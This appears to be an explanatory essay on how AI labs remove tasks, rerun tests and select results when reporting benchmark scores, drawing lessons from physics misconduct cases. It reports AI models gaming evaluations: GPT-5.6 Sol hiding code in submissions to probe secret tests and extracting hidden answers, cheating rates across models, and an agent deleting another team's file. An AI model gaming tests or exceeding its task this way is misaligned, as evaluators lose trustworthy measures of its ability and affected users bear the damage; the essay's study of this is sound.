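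The equipment around such a tiny sample also responds to the field, so physicists commonly measure that background separately and subtract it. This is legitimate, but the result can depend heavily on the background they choose. In an invented example, the instrument reads 100.3 and the background is taken to be 100.0, which leaves a signal of 0.3. If the background is really 100.2, the signal is only 0.1, so an error of 0.2% in the background has tripled the result.

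The paper disclosed the subtraction but did not give enough detail for readers to repeat the calculation. Van der Marel and Hirsch (2022), in *Extended Comment on Nature 586, 373 (2020) by E. Snider et al*, quote the original paper's statement that the background came from a non-superconducting sample of the material at 108 gigapascals, about a million times atmospheric pressure. After critics asked for more information, Dias's team released the disputed raw data in *Standard Superconductivity in Carbonaceous Sulfur Hydride* and continued to defend the discovery.

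*Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022. Its editors said that the authors had subtracted the background using a non-standard procedure that the paper did not describe, and that others had since questioned whether the procedure was valid. All the authors disagreed with the retraction. Dias said that the retraction concerned the team's methods and did not disprove that the material was a superconductor. He said the team would resubmit the paper with the procedure explained.

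The retraction did not settle whether anyone had committed misconduct. Rochester held three inquiries without interviewing Dias's students and found no wrongdoing, according to Inside Higher Ed. Meanwhile, Dias published another claim of room-temperature superconductivity in *Nature*, for a compound of lutetium and hydrogen, which the journal retracted in November 2023. Eight of his co-authors had said that the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, what measurements were made and how the data were processed, according to the retraction note quoted in 3DTested's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room Temperature Superconductor Paper (But Not LK-99)*. Dias denied wrongdoing.

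A further investigation, with a panel of independent physicists, concluded in 2024 that he had engaged in research misconduct. Its report described "profuse manipulations" of data, according to The Hindu. By November 2024 he no longer worked at the university.

The change of verdict is a reason to be cautious about an early finding of "no misconduct", especially when investigators have not spoken to the people who handled the data. In an AI lab, these people would include the engineers who ran the tests and wrote the grading scripts.

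### Millikan's oil drops

Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge was correct to within about 1% and helped earn him the 1923 Nobel Prize in Physics, but people still argue about whether he reported it honestly.

Millikan sprayed tiny drops of oil between two metal plates and timed each one as it fell under gravity and rose in an electric field. From these times he calculated the charge on the drop. The charges came out as whole-number multiples of one smallest value, which he took to be the charge of a single electron. His rival Felix Ehrenhaft claimed to have found smaller charges, so any drop that did not fit Millikan's pattern could have been evidence for Ehrenhaft's claim.

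In his 1913 paper, Millikan reported results for 58 drops and wrote that they were not a selected group, but all the drops he had experimented on during 60 consecutive days. His two notebooks, which Caltech has published in facsimile, contradict this. They run from October 1911 to April 1912 and record well over 100 drops, including some that he measured during those 60 days and left out of the paper. He also wrote comments beside his results, such as "beauty" for one he liked, which suggests that he sometimes judged a drop after seeing the charge it gave.

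In 1978 the historian Gerald Holton drew attention to the missing drops. Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, later recalculated the results and found that leaving the drops out had hardly changed Millikan's value for the charge. The omission mainly made the measurement look more precise than it was.

The hypothetical AI lab's five runs averaged 70.0% and ranged from 68.4% to 71.4%. If the lab drops the highest and lowest runs, the average rises only to 70.1%, but the range shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.4. A reader would think the model performed much more consistently than it did.

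The physicist David Goodstein wrote the best-known defence of Millikan, a 2001 article that Caltech recommends alongside the notebooks. Goodstein argued that Millikan had included every drop for which he had a complete series of observations, and had said so elsewhere in the paper. There were good reasons to abandon some drops. Very small ones, for instance, jittered too much as air molecules struck them, and large ones fell too fast to time accurately.

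This is a reasonable defence of much of the selection, but Millikan's sentence about 60 days was still false. Readers who took it literally would have believed that every drop had fit. SHiPS Resource Center's *Flirting with Fraud*, a page for science teachers, asks whether it matters if a scientist "tweaked" the data but got the right answer. It mattered in Millikan's case because his readers also needed to know how much the drops disagreed.

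### What decided the verdicts

Different bodies judged these cases by different standards, and historians judged Millikan long after his death, but similar considerations recur. Most concern what a researcher did and wrote, which is easier to establish than a state of mind. For example, the Delft experts could show from the measurements that the plateau was not robust, but their view of intent depended partly on conversations with the people under investigation.

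Disclosing a step made a large difference. The Delft paper disclosed that the group had made more than 60 devices, measured 11 extensively and found the hoped-for behaviour in two. The experts did not criticise it for leaving out the other devices, but they did criticise it for choosing one magnetic-field scan out of five without mentioning the rest. Dias's first retraction shows that a description can also be too vague to help. The useful test is whether someone with the raw data could follow the description and get the published number. "We corrected for grading errors" would fail because it omits which grades the lab changed and why.

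It also mattered whether researchers had chosen data for reasons unrelated to the result they wanted. The Delft group discarded devices that had manufacturing flaws or did not conduct electricity, and it could identify these faults without knowing whether a device would reach the target, but it chose which scans to publish because they reached the target. The simplest protection is to write down the selection criterion before seeing the results.

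That isn't always possible. The Delft devices changed over time, and the experts admitted that searching in any other way would have been almost hopeless. Evaluators also often discover a faulty task only because its score looks odd. They can still apply the new criterion to every model and task, including those whose scores they like, and report the result with and without the change.

In the 1974 speech that the Delft experts quoted on self-deception, Richard Feynman described what happens when researchers look harder for errors in unwelcome results. Millikan's value for the electron's charge was slightly too low because he had used the wrong figure for the viscosity of air. Later physicists' values rose only gradually towards the correct one. According to Feynman, when physicists got a result far above Millikan's, they searched for a mistake and found reasons to discard it, but they did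 not look so hard when a result was close to his. Each correction may have been justified, but together the corrections kept the published values too low.

Surviving raw data helped the Delft researchers as well as their critics. The experts checked samples of the plotted data against the raw files, and this supported their finding that the measurements were genuine. Without such data, nobody could confirm even the results Schön insisted were real. But Millikan is open to criticism only because he kept his notebooks, so a lab worried about its reputation might conclude that it is safer to delete its failed runs.

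HHS's rule only partly removes that incentive. Destroying records counts as evidence of misconduct if the institution proves that the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Refusing to hand over records that the researcher claims to have also counts. Neither provision applies if someone deletes files to save space before anyone complains, although the rule does not stop investigators from drawing their own conclusions. A duty to keep the raw record of an AI evaluation would therefore have to begin when the lab runs the test.

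Millikan's case also shows that a false claim of completeness can do damage. If he had written that he was reporting the 58 drops with complete observations, there would be much less to argue about. An evaluator makes the same kind of claim by writing "we ran the model on all 500 tasks" or "these are typical outputs". If the statement is false, it gives readers a reason not to ask what the lab left out, which they might have asked if the lab had said nothing. A lab that has dropped ten tasks should write "490 of 500 tasks" beside the score and explain why it left out the other ten.

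## Removing tasks and runs from the results

Two hypothetical labs each test a model on the same 500 coding tasks, and each model solves 350. Both labs then delete the same three tasks, which their models had failed, and report a score of 70.4% instead of 70.0%. The first lab's log has a note, dated the day before grading, in which an engineer says they found those three tasks in a training data file. The second lab has no such note but gives the same explanation when asked.

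The published scores are identical, and the second lab may be telling the truth, but an outsider can check only the first lab's account. The date shows that the engineer chose the three tasks before anyone knew the model had failed them. Because the note identifies the file, a reviewer can also search the file for the other 497 tasks and see whether the lab kept any contaminated ones that the model had solved. At the second lab, someone could have searched the 150 failures for reasons to delete a few, and with that many to choose from, they would probably have found three.

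Therefore, only the first deletion is acceptable. This is harsh on the second lab if its explanation is true, but readers cannot tell whether a lab without records is honest.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the labs, uses 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It leaves out the other 16 because they do not run reliably on its computers. Some of their tests need network access, which Epoch AI blocks to prevent cheating, and others need versions of software that are incompatible with each other. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* gives the number of missing tasks, the typical reasons and an estimate of the effect on scores.

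### How far a removal can move a score

Suppose a model solves S of N tasks, including d of the k tasks that the evaluator then removes. The score changes from S/N to (S − d)/(N − k). It rises if the model did worse on the removed tasks than on the whole set (d/k < S/N), and falls if it did better.

The table shows the possible scores for an invented model that solves 400 of 500 tasks, or 80%.

| Tasks kept | Tasks removed | Score if it had solved all the removed tasks | Score if it had solved none of them |
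|---|---|---|---|
| 489 | 11 | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| 484 | 16 | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| 477 | 23 | 79.0% | 83.9% |
| 418 | 82 | 76.1% | 95.7% |

The first three rows match subsets that evaluators have used. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 489 tasks and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Anthropic later fixed the tasks it had been leaving out and used all 500. The last row shows what would happen if an evaluator removed every task that OpenAI found faulty in a 2026 audit.

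Removing a few tasks usually changes a score much less than the range in the table allows. Epoch AI calculates that removing the 16 tasks would have moved GPT-5 Mini's score on a public leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. Models had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, so most were not impossible. But a reader comparing one company's score on 477 tasks with another's on 500 can't know that the effect was small. The invented model's possible scores span almost five points, enough to reverse a close ranking.

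A lab can narrow the range by stating how many of the removed tasks its model had solved. If a task would not run, it has no grade, and the lab can only give the two extremes. Epoch AI does this for its own subset, noting that a model that solved all 484 remaining tasks and would have failed the other 16 would gain 3.2 points from the removal.

### When the equipment fails

Infrastructure failures are common in long tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, starts six runs of every task, about a thousand in all, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The runs would in theory take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its own systems break or a task needs fixing.

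Removing a run that a server fault has spoiled is easy to defend if the evaluator checks every run for the fault. Like the physicists Feynman described, engineers look hardest at unwelcome results, and they don't examine a run that passes despite a fault. Suppose a network problem affects 20 of a lab's 500 runs. The model passes 14 of the 20 and fails six, and its score over all 500 is 350, or 70.0%. If the lab investigates only the failures, it removes the six affected runs that failed and reports 350 out of 494, or 70.9%, gaining almost a point even though every run it removed had a real fault. If it removes all 20 affected runs, it reports 336 out of 480, which is still 70.0%.

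The evaluator should therefore define a fault by something other than the grade, such as a lost connection in the server's log, and then search the logs of every run by every model for it. A script can do this before anyone looks at the results.

Runs that end early because of the model's own behaviour should stay in the results. Epoch AI sets a large limit on how much text each model can read and write. A model that exceeds the limit has to submit its work as it stands, and Epoch AI grades that work. Epoch AI has seen models reach the limit only in unusual cases, such as getting stuck in a loop. Dropping those runs as technical failures would hide a weakness in the model, just as dropping timed-out tasks hides a model's slowness.

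### Tasks that reject correct answers

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by removing tasks from an older benchmark, which draws on public software projects. In 2024 it had each of 1,699 tasks from that benchmark reviewed by three software engineers, and kept 500 that seemed fair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many of those 500 were faulty after all.

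For the new audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model on the benchmark 64 times and selected 138 tasks that the model did not consistently solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was that the tests accepted only solutions written in one particular way. In one task, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the instructions. A programmer could fix the software perfectly, give the function another name and fail. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for work that the instructions did not mention. The instructions for one of these tasks described a single bug in a mathematics program, but the tests also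 covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

There is a good case for removing such tasks, since failing them is weak evidence of a model's inability. But the effect on the score depends on how many of them the model solved. If the invented model with 400 solved tasks had solved none of the 82, removing them would raise its score from 80% to 400 out of 418, or 95.7%. If it had solved 31 of them, the new score would be 369 out of 418, or 88.3%.

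The figure of 31 comes from another OpenAI finding, that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. One required an option called "edit_only", which the instructions did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the software's developers had introduced this option around version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from its training data, and it used the information to pass a test that a programmer without it would have failed.

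Two models that tie at 80% on the full benchmark could end up more than seven points apart once the faulty tasks are removed. Removing them would then make the comparison fairer, because the model with the lower new score got part of its original score from memorized answers. A rule against ever changing the task list would preserve the misleading tie.

### Why it is not enough to audit the failures

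OpenAI chose which tasks to audit based on which ones a model failed. This is an efficient way to find tests that reject correct answers but would be a poor way to produce a corrected score.

Suppose a model solved 400 tasks and failed 100, and one task in ten is faulty in each group. Auditing all 500 tasks would remove 40 successes and 10 failures, leaving a score of 360 out of 450, still 80%. Auditing only the failures would remove 10 tasks and raise the score to 400 out of 490, or 81.6%, even if the reviewers judged every task correctly.

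The bias is worse if some tests accept wrong answers. Those answers count as successes, so reviewers who examine only failures will rarely find these tests. They will remove faults that lower the model's score but leave in those that raise it.

The comparison also depends on whose failures the reviewers examine. If a lab audits only the tasks that its own model failed, faulty tasks that only a rival model failed will count against the rival. The lab could score both models on the same remaining tasks and still favour its own.

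None of this undermines OpenAI's main conclusion. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark even if the other 418 are perfect. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%, and the best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress. But it would be a mistake to apply the 59.4% rate to the whole benchmark, or to subtract the 82 tasks and call the result a corrected score. OpenAI did neither, and instead stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

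A lab that wants to publish a corrected score should have reviewers audit every task that any of the compared models failed, mixed with a random sample of the tasks they all passed, without showing the reviewers the grades. If the sample also contains faulty tasks, the lab has to audit the remaining passed tasks. This takes more work. OpenAI's audit required at least 828 individual reviews, and covering all 500 tasks in the same way would have taken 3,000. A lab that doesn't have the resources for this can publish the original score and state how many faulty tasks it knows about.

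### Contaminated tasks

Removing contaminated tasks usually lowers a score, because a model is more likely to solve a task it has seen. A lab is therefore more likely to be tempted to stop looking for contamination too soon than to remove too many tasks, so the three deletions in the opening example are a reason to check the other 497 tasks. Both models had failed the tasks that their labs removed as contaminated, which is possible but less common than solving them.

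Outsiders normally can't search a lab's training data, so OpenAI tested for contamination by questioning the models. It gave GPT-5 the details of each SWE-bench Verified task and up to 15 turns to get three other models to reproduce them: a version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of the instructions and the solution when given only a task's identification number.

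A test like this can show that a model has seen a task but can't show that it hasn't, because a model may have learned from a solution without being able to recite it. If an evaluator removes from each model's results only the tasks that model could recite, the models will be scored on different tasks, which makes their results harder to compare. The evaluator should instead remove a task from every model's results if any of the models has seen it.

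With many models, that rule may leave too few tasks to be useful. The remaining tasks would also be suspect, since they came from the same public sources. Retiring the benchmark, as OpenAI did, then makes more sense than trimming it. Others can reasonably disagree about when a benchmark should be retired. Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "flawed" but still publishes scores on it.

### Runs in which the model cheated

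It is hardest to decide whether to remove a run when the model found a way to pass without doing the task. Evaluators can prevent some of these shortcuts. Epoch AI, for example, deletes the later history of each software project from the test computer because it contains the human programmer's solution. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a task using information it was not supposed to have. But evaluators can't foresee every shortcut, so they have to decide how to count runs in which a model found one.

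In June 2026, this decision changed one result by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then a new OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than it had found in any public model tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its trial submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

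METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which expresses ability as the length of a task. It first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the model on all the tasks and fits a curve that shows how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

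p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b determines how steeply the curve falls, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A horizon of two hours means the model is expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. It does not mean the model works for two hours, and models are usually much faster than people.

METR calculated the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways.

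| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. A model that cheats has not done what the task required, and somebody who needed the work would not have received it. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so the result can understate its ability.

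Counting the runs as successes avoids that problem, and finding an exploit can itself take considerable skill. But a model that reads the answer has not shown that it could have worked it out, so this treatment makes sense mainly as an upper limit.

Leaving the runs out is not a neutral compromise when cheating is related to a task's difficulty. In this test, it left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks. Long tasks largely determine where a capable model's curve falls to 50%, so without them the curve could cross that level almost anywhere. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

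METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Its task suite was already unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three estimates were far beyond that. The choice also affected the model's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores provided by OpenAI.

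METR handled the uncertainty well by publishing all three numbers together and explaining why it did not trust them. If it had published only the 11.3 hours from its standard method, it would have broken none of its own rules, but readers would not have known how much the result depended on the treatment of cheating.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help locate the point where a strong model begins to fail, but a model can cheat on those too.

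### Failed human attempts

A time horizon also depends on a less conspicuous removal, because METR bases the length of a task only on the people who completed it. Suppose two people finish a task in two and eight hours, and a third gives up after ten. METR takes the geometric mean of the two successful times, √(2 × 8), and counts the task as four hours long, although the third attempt suggests that it can take more than ten.

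In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that people often failed tasks for irrelevant reasons, and acknowledged that including these failed attempts would make the tasks look longer. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, later recalculated the results with the failed attempts included. The models' time horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The time that horizons take to double, which METR considers more important, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

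METR's removal of failed human attempts barely affected the conclusion about how fast AI is improving, but it changed the horizons estimated for individual models, which matter to a reader who wants to know whether a particular model can do a day's work. Millikan's omission of drops likewise left one conclusion almost intact and changed another. METR's removal is acceptable because METR disclosed the rule and released data that let an outsider test it, but anyone who quotes a single model's horizon should mention that the estimate leaves out failed human attempts.

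### Why one rule affects models unequally

An evaluator can apply the same rule about cheating to every model and still change their ranking, because some models cheat far more than others. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as 62.8%.

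Each rate is an average over 25 scenarios, which Gray Swan wrote and ran five times per variant. Its definition of cheating is broader than METR's. In one scenario, an agent that had to free storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates therefore don't predict how often a model would cheat on, say, SWE-bench Verified. METR also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

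Cheating rates can differ greatly between models. Suppose three models cheat in 0.8%, 8.0% and 62.8% of their runs on a benchmark, that cheating always earns a pass, and that each model solves the task honestly in 60% of its other runs.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Model that cheats in 0.8% of runs | Model that cheats in 8.0% | Model that cheats in 62.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 60.3% | 63.2% | 85.1% |
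| Leave them out | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Count them as failures | 59.5% | 55.2% | 22.3% |

Depending on the rule, the third model comes first by a wide margin, ties, or comes last by a wide margin. The first model's score hardly changes, so the lab that made it could choose any of the three rules with little effect on its own result, and it would know which rule was worst for its rivals.

The invented models tie in the middle row only because they cheat equally often on easy and hard tasks. Suppose instead that a benchmark has 300 easy tasks and 200 hard ones, and two equally capable models can solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones without cheating. The first never cheats and scores 330 out of 500, or 66%. The second cheats on 150 of the hard tasks and solves 15 of the other 50. If the evaluator leaves out the cheating runs, the second model scores 285 out of 350, or 81%,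 because this removes most of its hard tasks. If the evaluator counts those runs as failures, the second model scores 57%.

An evaluator could get back to 66% by calculating the success rate separately for easy and hard tasks and giving the hard ones their original weight. This requires enough runs without cheating on both kinds of task, which METR did not have for several of its longest tasks. It also assumes that the hard tasks on which the model cheated were no harder than the other hard tasks.

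Detection is another source of unequal treatment. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, uses an AI monitor that reads a model's full sequence of reasoning and actions. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, but treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, and also warns that its tool may have missed others.

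If reviewers miss a run in which the model cheated, it stays in the results as an honest success. If a model cheats in 30% of its runs and reviewers catch four-fifths of those, false successes still make up 6% of all its runs. Reviewers will miss more if the model hides its cheating better. The evaluator should therefore publish an estimate of how many cases its method misses and check a sample of the unflagged runs.

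### A proposed line for removals

A lab may remove a task or run if it has a fault that someone could identify without knowing the grade. The lab must then remove every task or run with the same fault, whether it was a success or a failure, from the results of every model in the comparison. Before anyone sees the scores, the lab should record the reason, the date and who made the decision. Beside the published score, it should state the original number of tasks or runs, how many remain, and why the others are missing, as in "484 of 500 tasks; 16 would not run on our systems". The score before the removal can go in the technical documentation, but if the difference would change a ranking or another conclusion that readers are likely to draw, both scores belong in the table.

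A lab doesn't need to disclose that it removed runs that were never meant to count, such as those it labelled as trials before starting them. A removal is unacceptable if the lab made it because of the result, applied it only to some of the models it compares, or can't produce a record of the reason.

Labs should normally keep cheating runs in the total and count them as failures. This is a decision about grading, but it avoids the distortion of discarding hard tasks. The lab should report the number of these runs beside the score and also calculate the result under the other two treatments. If the three results support different conclusions, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the lab should not put any one of them in a headline.

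Evaluators who discover a fault only after seeing a strange score can still remove the affected tasks if, as the misconduct cases suggested, they search every model's results for the same fault and report the scores with and without the removal. They also have to record that they found the fault after seeing the score. Some evaluators will object that people will quote the earlier score even though it contains a known error. This is a real drawback, but without the earlier score readers could not see how much the removal changed the results.

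If publishing the list of deleted tasks could expose a private test, the lab can publish how many tasks it deleted and show the list to an outside reviewer in confidence.

A lab could also follow the wording of the proposal but evade its purpose by writing a criterion in advance that is vague enough to fit almost anything. If the criterion were "We exclude ambiguous tasks", a reviewer could find ambiguity wherever the model had failed. The lab can guard against this by having several reviewers apply the criterion without seeing the grades and publishing how often they disagreed.

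## Repeating runs and choosing which result to report

A lab can also raise its score by running the test again, without removing anything. Many repeats are harmless, and some are necessary because the result of a single run depends partly on chance. But people often confuse four practices that involve more than one attempt.

| Practice | How the result is chosen | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
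| Rerunning after a documented fault | The log shows which attempts to replace | None on average |
| Averaging planned repeats | Every run counts | None on average, but less uncertainty |
| Giving the system several attempts | By the system, its user or the grader | Often higher, because it measures something different |
| Keeping the best of several results | By the lab, after it has seen the scores | Higher, even if all the runs were equally good |

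### Reruns and planned averages

The hypothetical lab, whose five runs on 500 coding tasks averaged 70.0%, repeated ten attempts that a server failure had cut off. This was fair because the lab would have repeated them whether or not the model had been about to solve the tasks. Repeating attempts because the model had failed the tasks would be unfair.

Suppose the lab gives the model a second try at every failed task, in case a server problem caused the failure. On the 100 tasks that the model solves about half the time, the second try turns about 25 failures into passes. This raises the score from 70% to 75%, even though nothing was wrong with the server.

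Something similar can happen with whole runs. An engineer who gets a disappointing score may suspect a bad setting, run the test again and believe the second result. If she does this whenever the first score is below the model's true average, and always keeps the second, her published scores will on average be 0.4 standard deviations too high. The lab's five runs had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so that is about half a point. She may think she is being careful, and the second score will sometimes be lower than the first.

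Averaging repeated runs doesn't fully remove the bias from choosing which result to report if a researcher decides when to stop after seeing the results. If she adds a second run only when the first is below average, and publishes the mean of the two, she still gains 0.2 standard deviations on average. The lab therefore has to fix the number of runs before it starts.

### Several attempts at each task

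Pass@1 is the chance that a model solves a task in one attempt, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 40% chance of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, it fails five times in a row with probability 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. Its pass@5 on that task is therefore 92.2%.

This calculation works for a single task but not for a benchmark average. A model that always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 40% on both pass@1 and pass@5. An evaluator has to estimate pass@k for each task and then average the estimates.

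If the evaluator makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the usual estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only failures. It is zero if there are fewer than k failures. With four successes in ten attempts, 6 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, which gives an estimate of 97.6%.

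That estimate is higher than the true 92.2% for a model with a 40% chance, but another ten attempts might include only two or three successes and give a lower one. Over many repetitions the estimates average 92.2%, so statisticians call the estimator unbiased. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, which uses the observed success rate c/n, gives 86.7% on average with ten attempts at this task, which is too low.

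Reporting a pass@5 score is honest if the score is labeled as pass@5 and someone could use the model that way, by generating five answers and picking out a correct one. A mathematician, for example, can use software to check five proofs and keep a valid one. But someone who asks a chatbot five times about a drug dose may get five different answers, and lacks the answer key that the benchmark's grader uses to identify the right one.

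A system can make several attempts at a problem, choose among them without the answer key, for example by writing and running tests, and then submit one answer. The resulting score is genuine, but it is the score of a slower and more expensive system than one that makes a single attempt. The lab should state the number of attempts so that buyers know what they would be paying for.

Majority voting is a simple method in which the model answers the same question many times and the system selects the most common answer. It works best for questions with short answers that are easy to compare, such as numbers. Voting can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote over 64 attempts, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 95% of the time. If the model picks the right answer only 40% of the time, the vote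 is right about 5% of the time.

### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025 xAI launched Grok 3, which it described in *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), and published charts that included the model's scores on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition for school students. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains that xAI's highest scores came from a vote over 64 attempts, known as cons@64 ("consensus at 64"). An OpenAI employee objected that people were comparing these scores with a score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high that did not use voting.

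| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6 | Not in xAI's chart |

When scored on a single attempt, the OpenAI model beat both xAI models. Voting also reversed the order of the two xAI models, so a reader could not have corrected for it by subtracting the same amount from each score.

Igor Babuschkin of xAI called the accusation completely wrong and, according to LatestLY, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used." This is a reasonable defence of voting, but it doesn't justify comparing two companies' models using different numbers of attempts. Tech Edition pointed out that OpenAI's earlier charts had mostly compared its own models with each other. Mixing attempt counts can mislead there too, but a reader choosing between two companies needs scores produced in the same way. An independent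 researcher later made a chart showing nearly every model's score with 64 votes.

By August 2026 xAI was comparing its own model with its rivals' best scores, which worked against its model. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, xAI explained in a footnote to the Grok 4.6 launch table that it used the best score each rival had reported or that was publicly available. Rivals had the best score in seven of the table's ten rows.

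### How much luck the best of several runs contains

Suppose N runs are equally good, so that their scores differ only by chance, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of them has an expected score of:

E[best] = μ + e(N) × σ, where e(N) = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here Φ(x) is the chance that one score lies less than x standard deviations above the mean, and φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at that point. The chance that all N scores lie below x is Φ(x)^N, and the integral gives how far above the mean the highest score lies on average. The results below use the lab's standard deviation of 1.2 points.

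| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best over the mean, in standard deviations | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 2.7 |

The lab's best run scored 71.4%, which happens to match the 1.4 points above average that the formula predicts. If two labs had equally good models, and one published a single run while the other published the best of 27, the second lab's model would appear 2.4 points better on average.

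In practice, labs often choose among different prompts, harnesses or versions of a model, and some of these really are better than others. The spread in their scores then comes from two sources, real differences (σ_true) and luck (σ_noise). The best score is expected to exceed the average by:

e(N) × √(σ_true² + σ_noise²)

The share of the best candidate's lead over the average that is real is σ_true² / (σ_true² + σ_noise²), where σ_true is the standard deviation of the candidates' true scores and σ_noise is that of the measurement noise. If both are 1.2 points, the best of 27 candidates should lead the average by about 3.4 points. If the lab tested the winner again, that lead would shrink to about 1.7 points.

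Choosing the candidate with the best score is sensible, but publishing the score used to choose it is a mistake. The lab can avoid this by running the chosen candidate again and publishing only the new runs. If the new runs use the same tasks, the candidate may still be unusually well suited to them, and removing that advantage requires new tasks.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

The most detailed dispute over this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into an Arena Score using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for ranking competitors that have not all played each other. A model with a 50-point lead over another should win about 57% of their contests, ignoring ties.

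*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data covering two million of these contests and 243 public models from 42 providers. It found that the site let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish a score only for the one they released. The site left private contests out of its public data, so the researchers collected 5,864 contests themselves between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

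They traced 27 private variants to Meta in the months before it released its Llama 4 models, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. They found none from academic labs. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on a separate leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it, and the months they studied favoured a high count for Meta, which was about to launch. (A separate complaint about Llama 4 was that the variant on the leaderboard differed from the model Meta released.)

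Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they estimated the benefit of selection by simulation. They report in the main text that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points, but a summary box gives about 100 points for ten variants. Their appendix is more consistent with the 50-point figure. In another simulation, a company with weaker models on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose its best variant, while the rival submitted only one.

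They also ran an experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of these scores were uncertain by around 20 points either way, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies is an ordinary result of chance. This supports the researchers' argument, since a company that could hide the lower score would have gained several places without improving its model. The 38-point gap is more likely to reflect a real difference, but one pair of models is weak evidence about how much companies usually gain.

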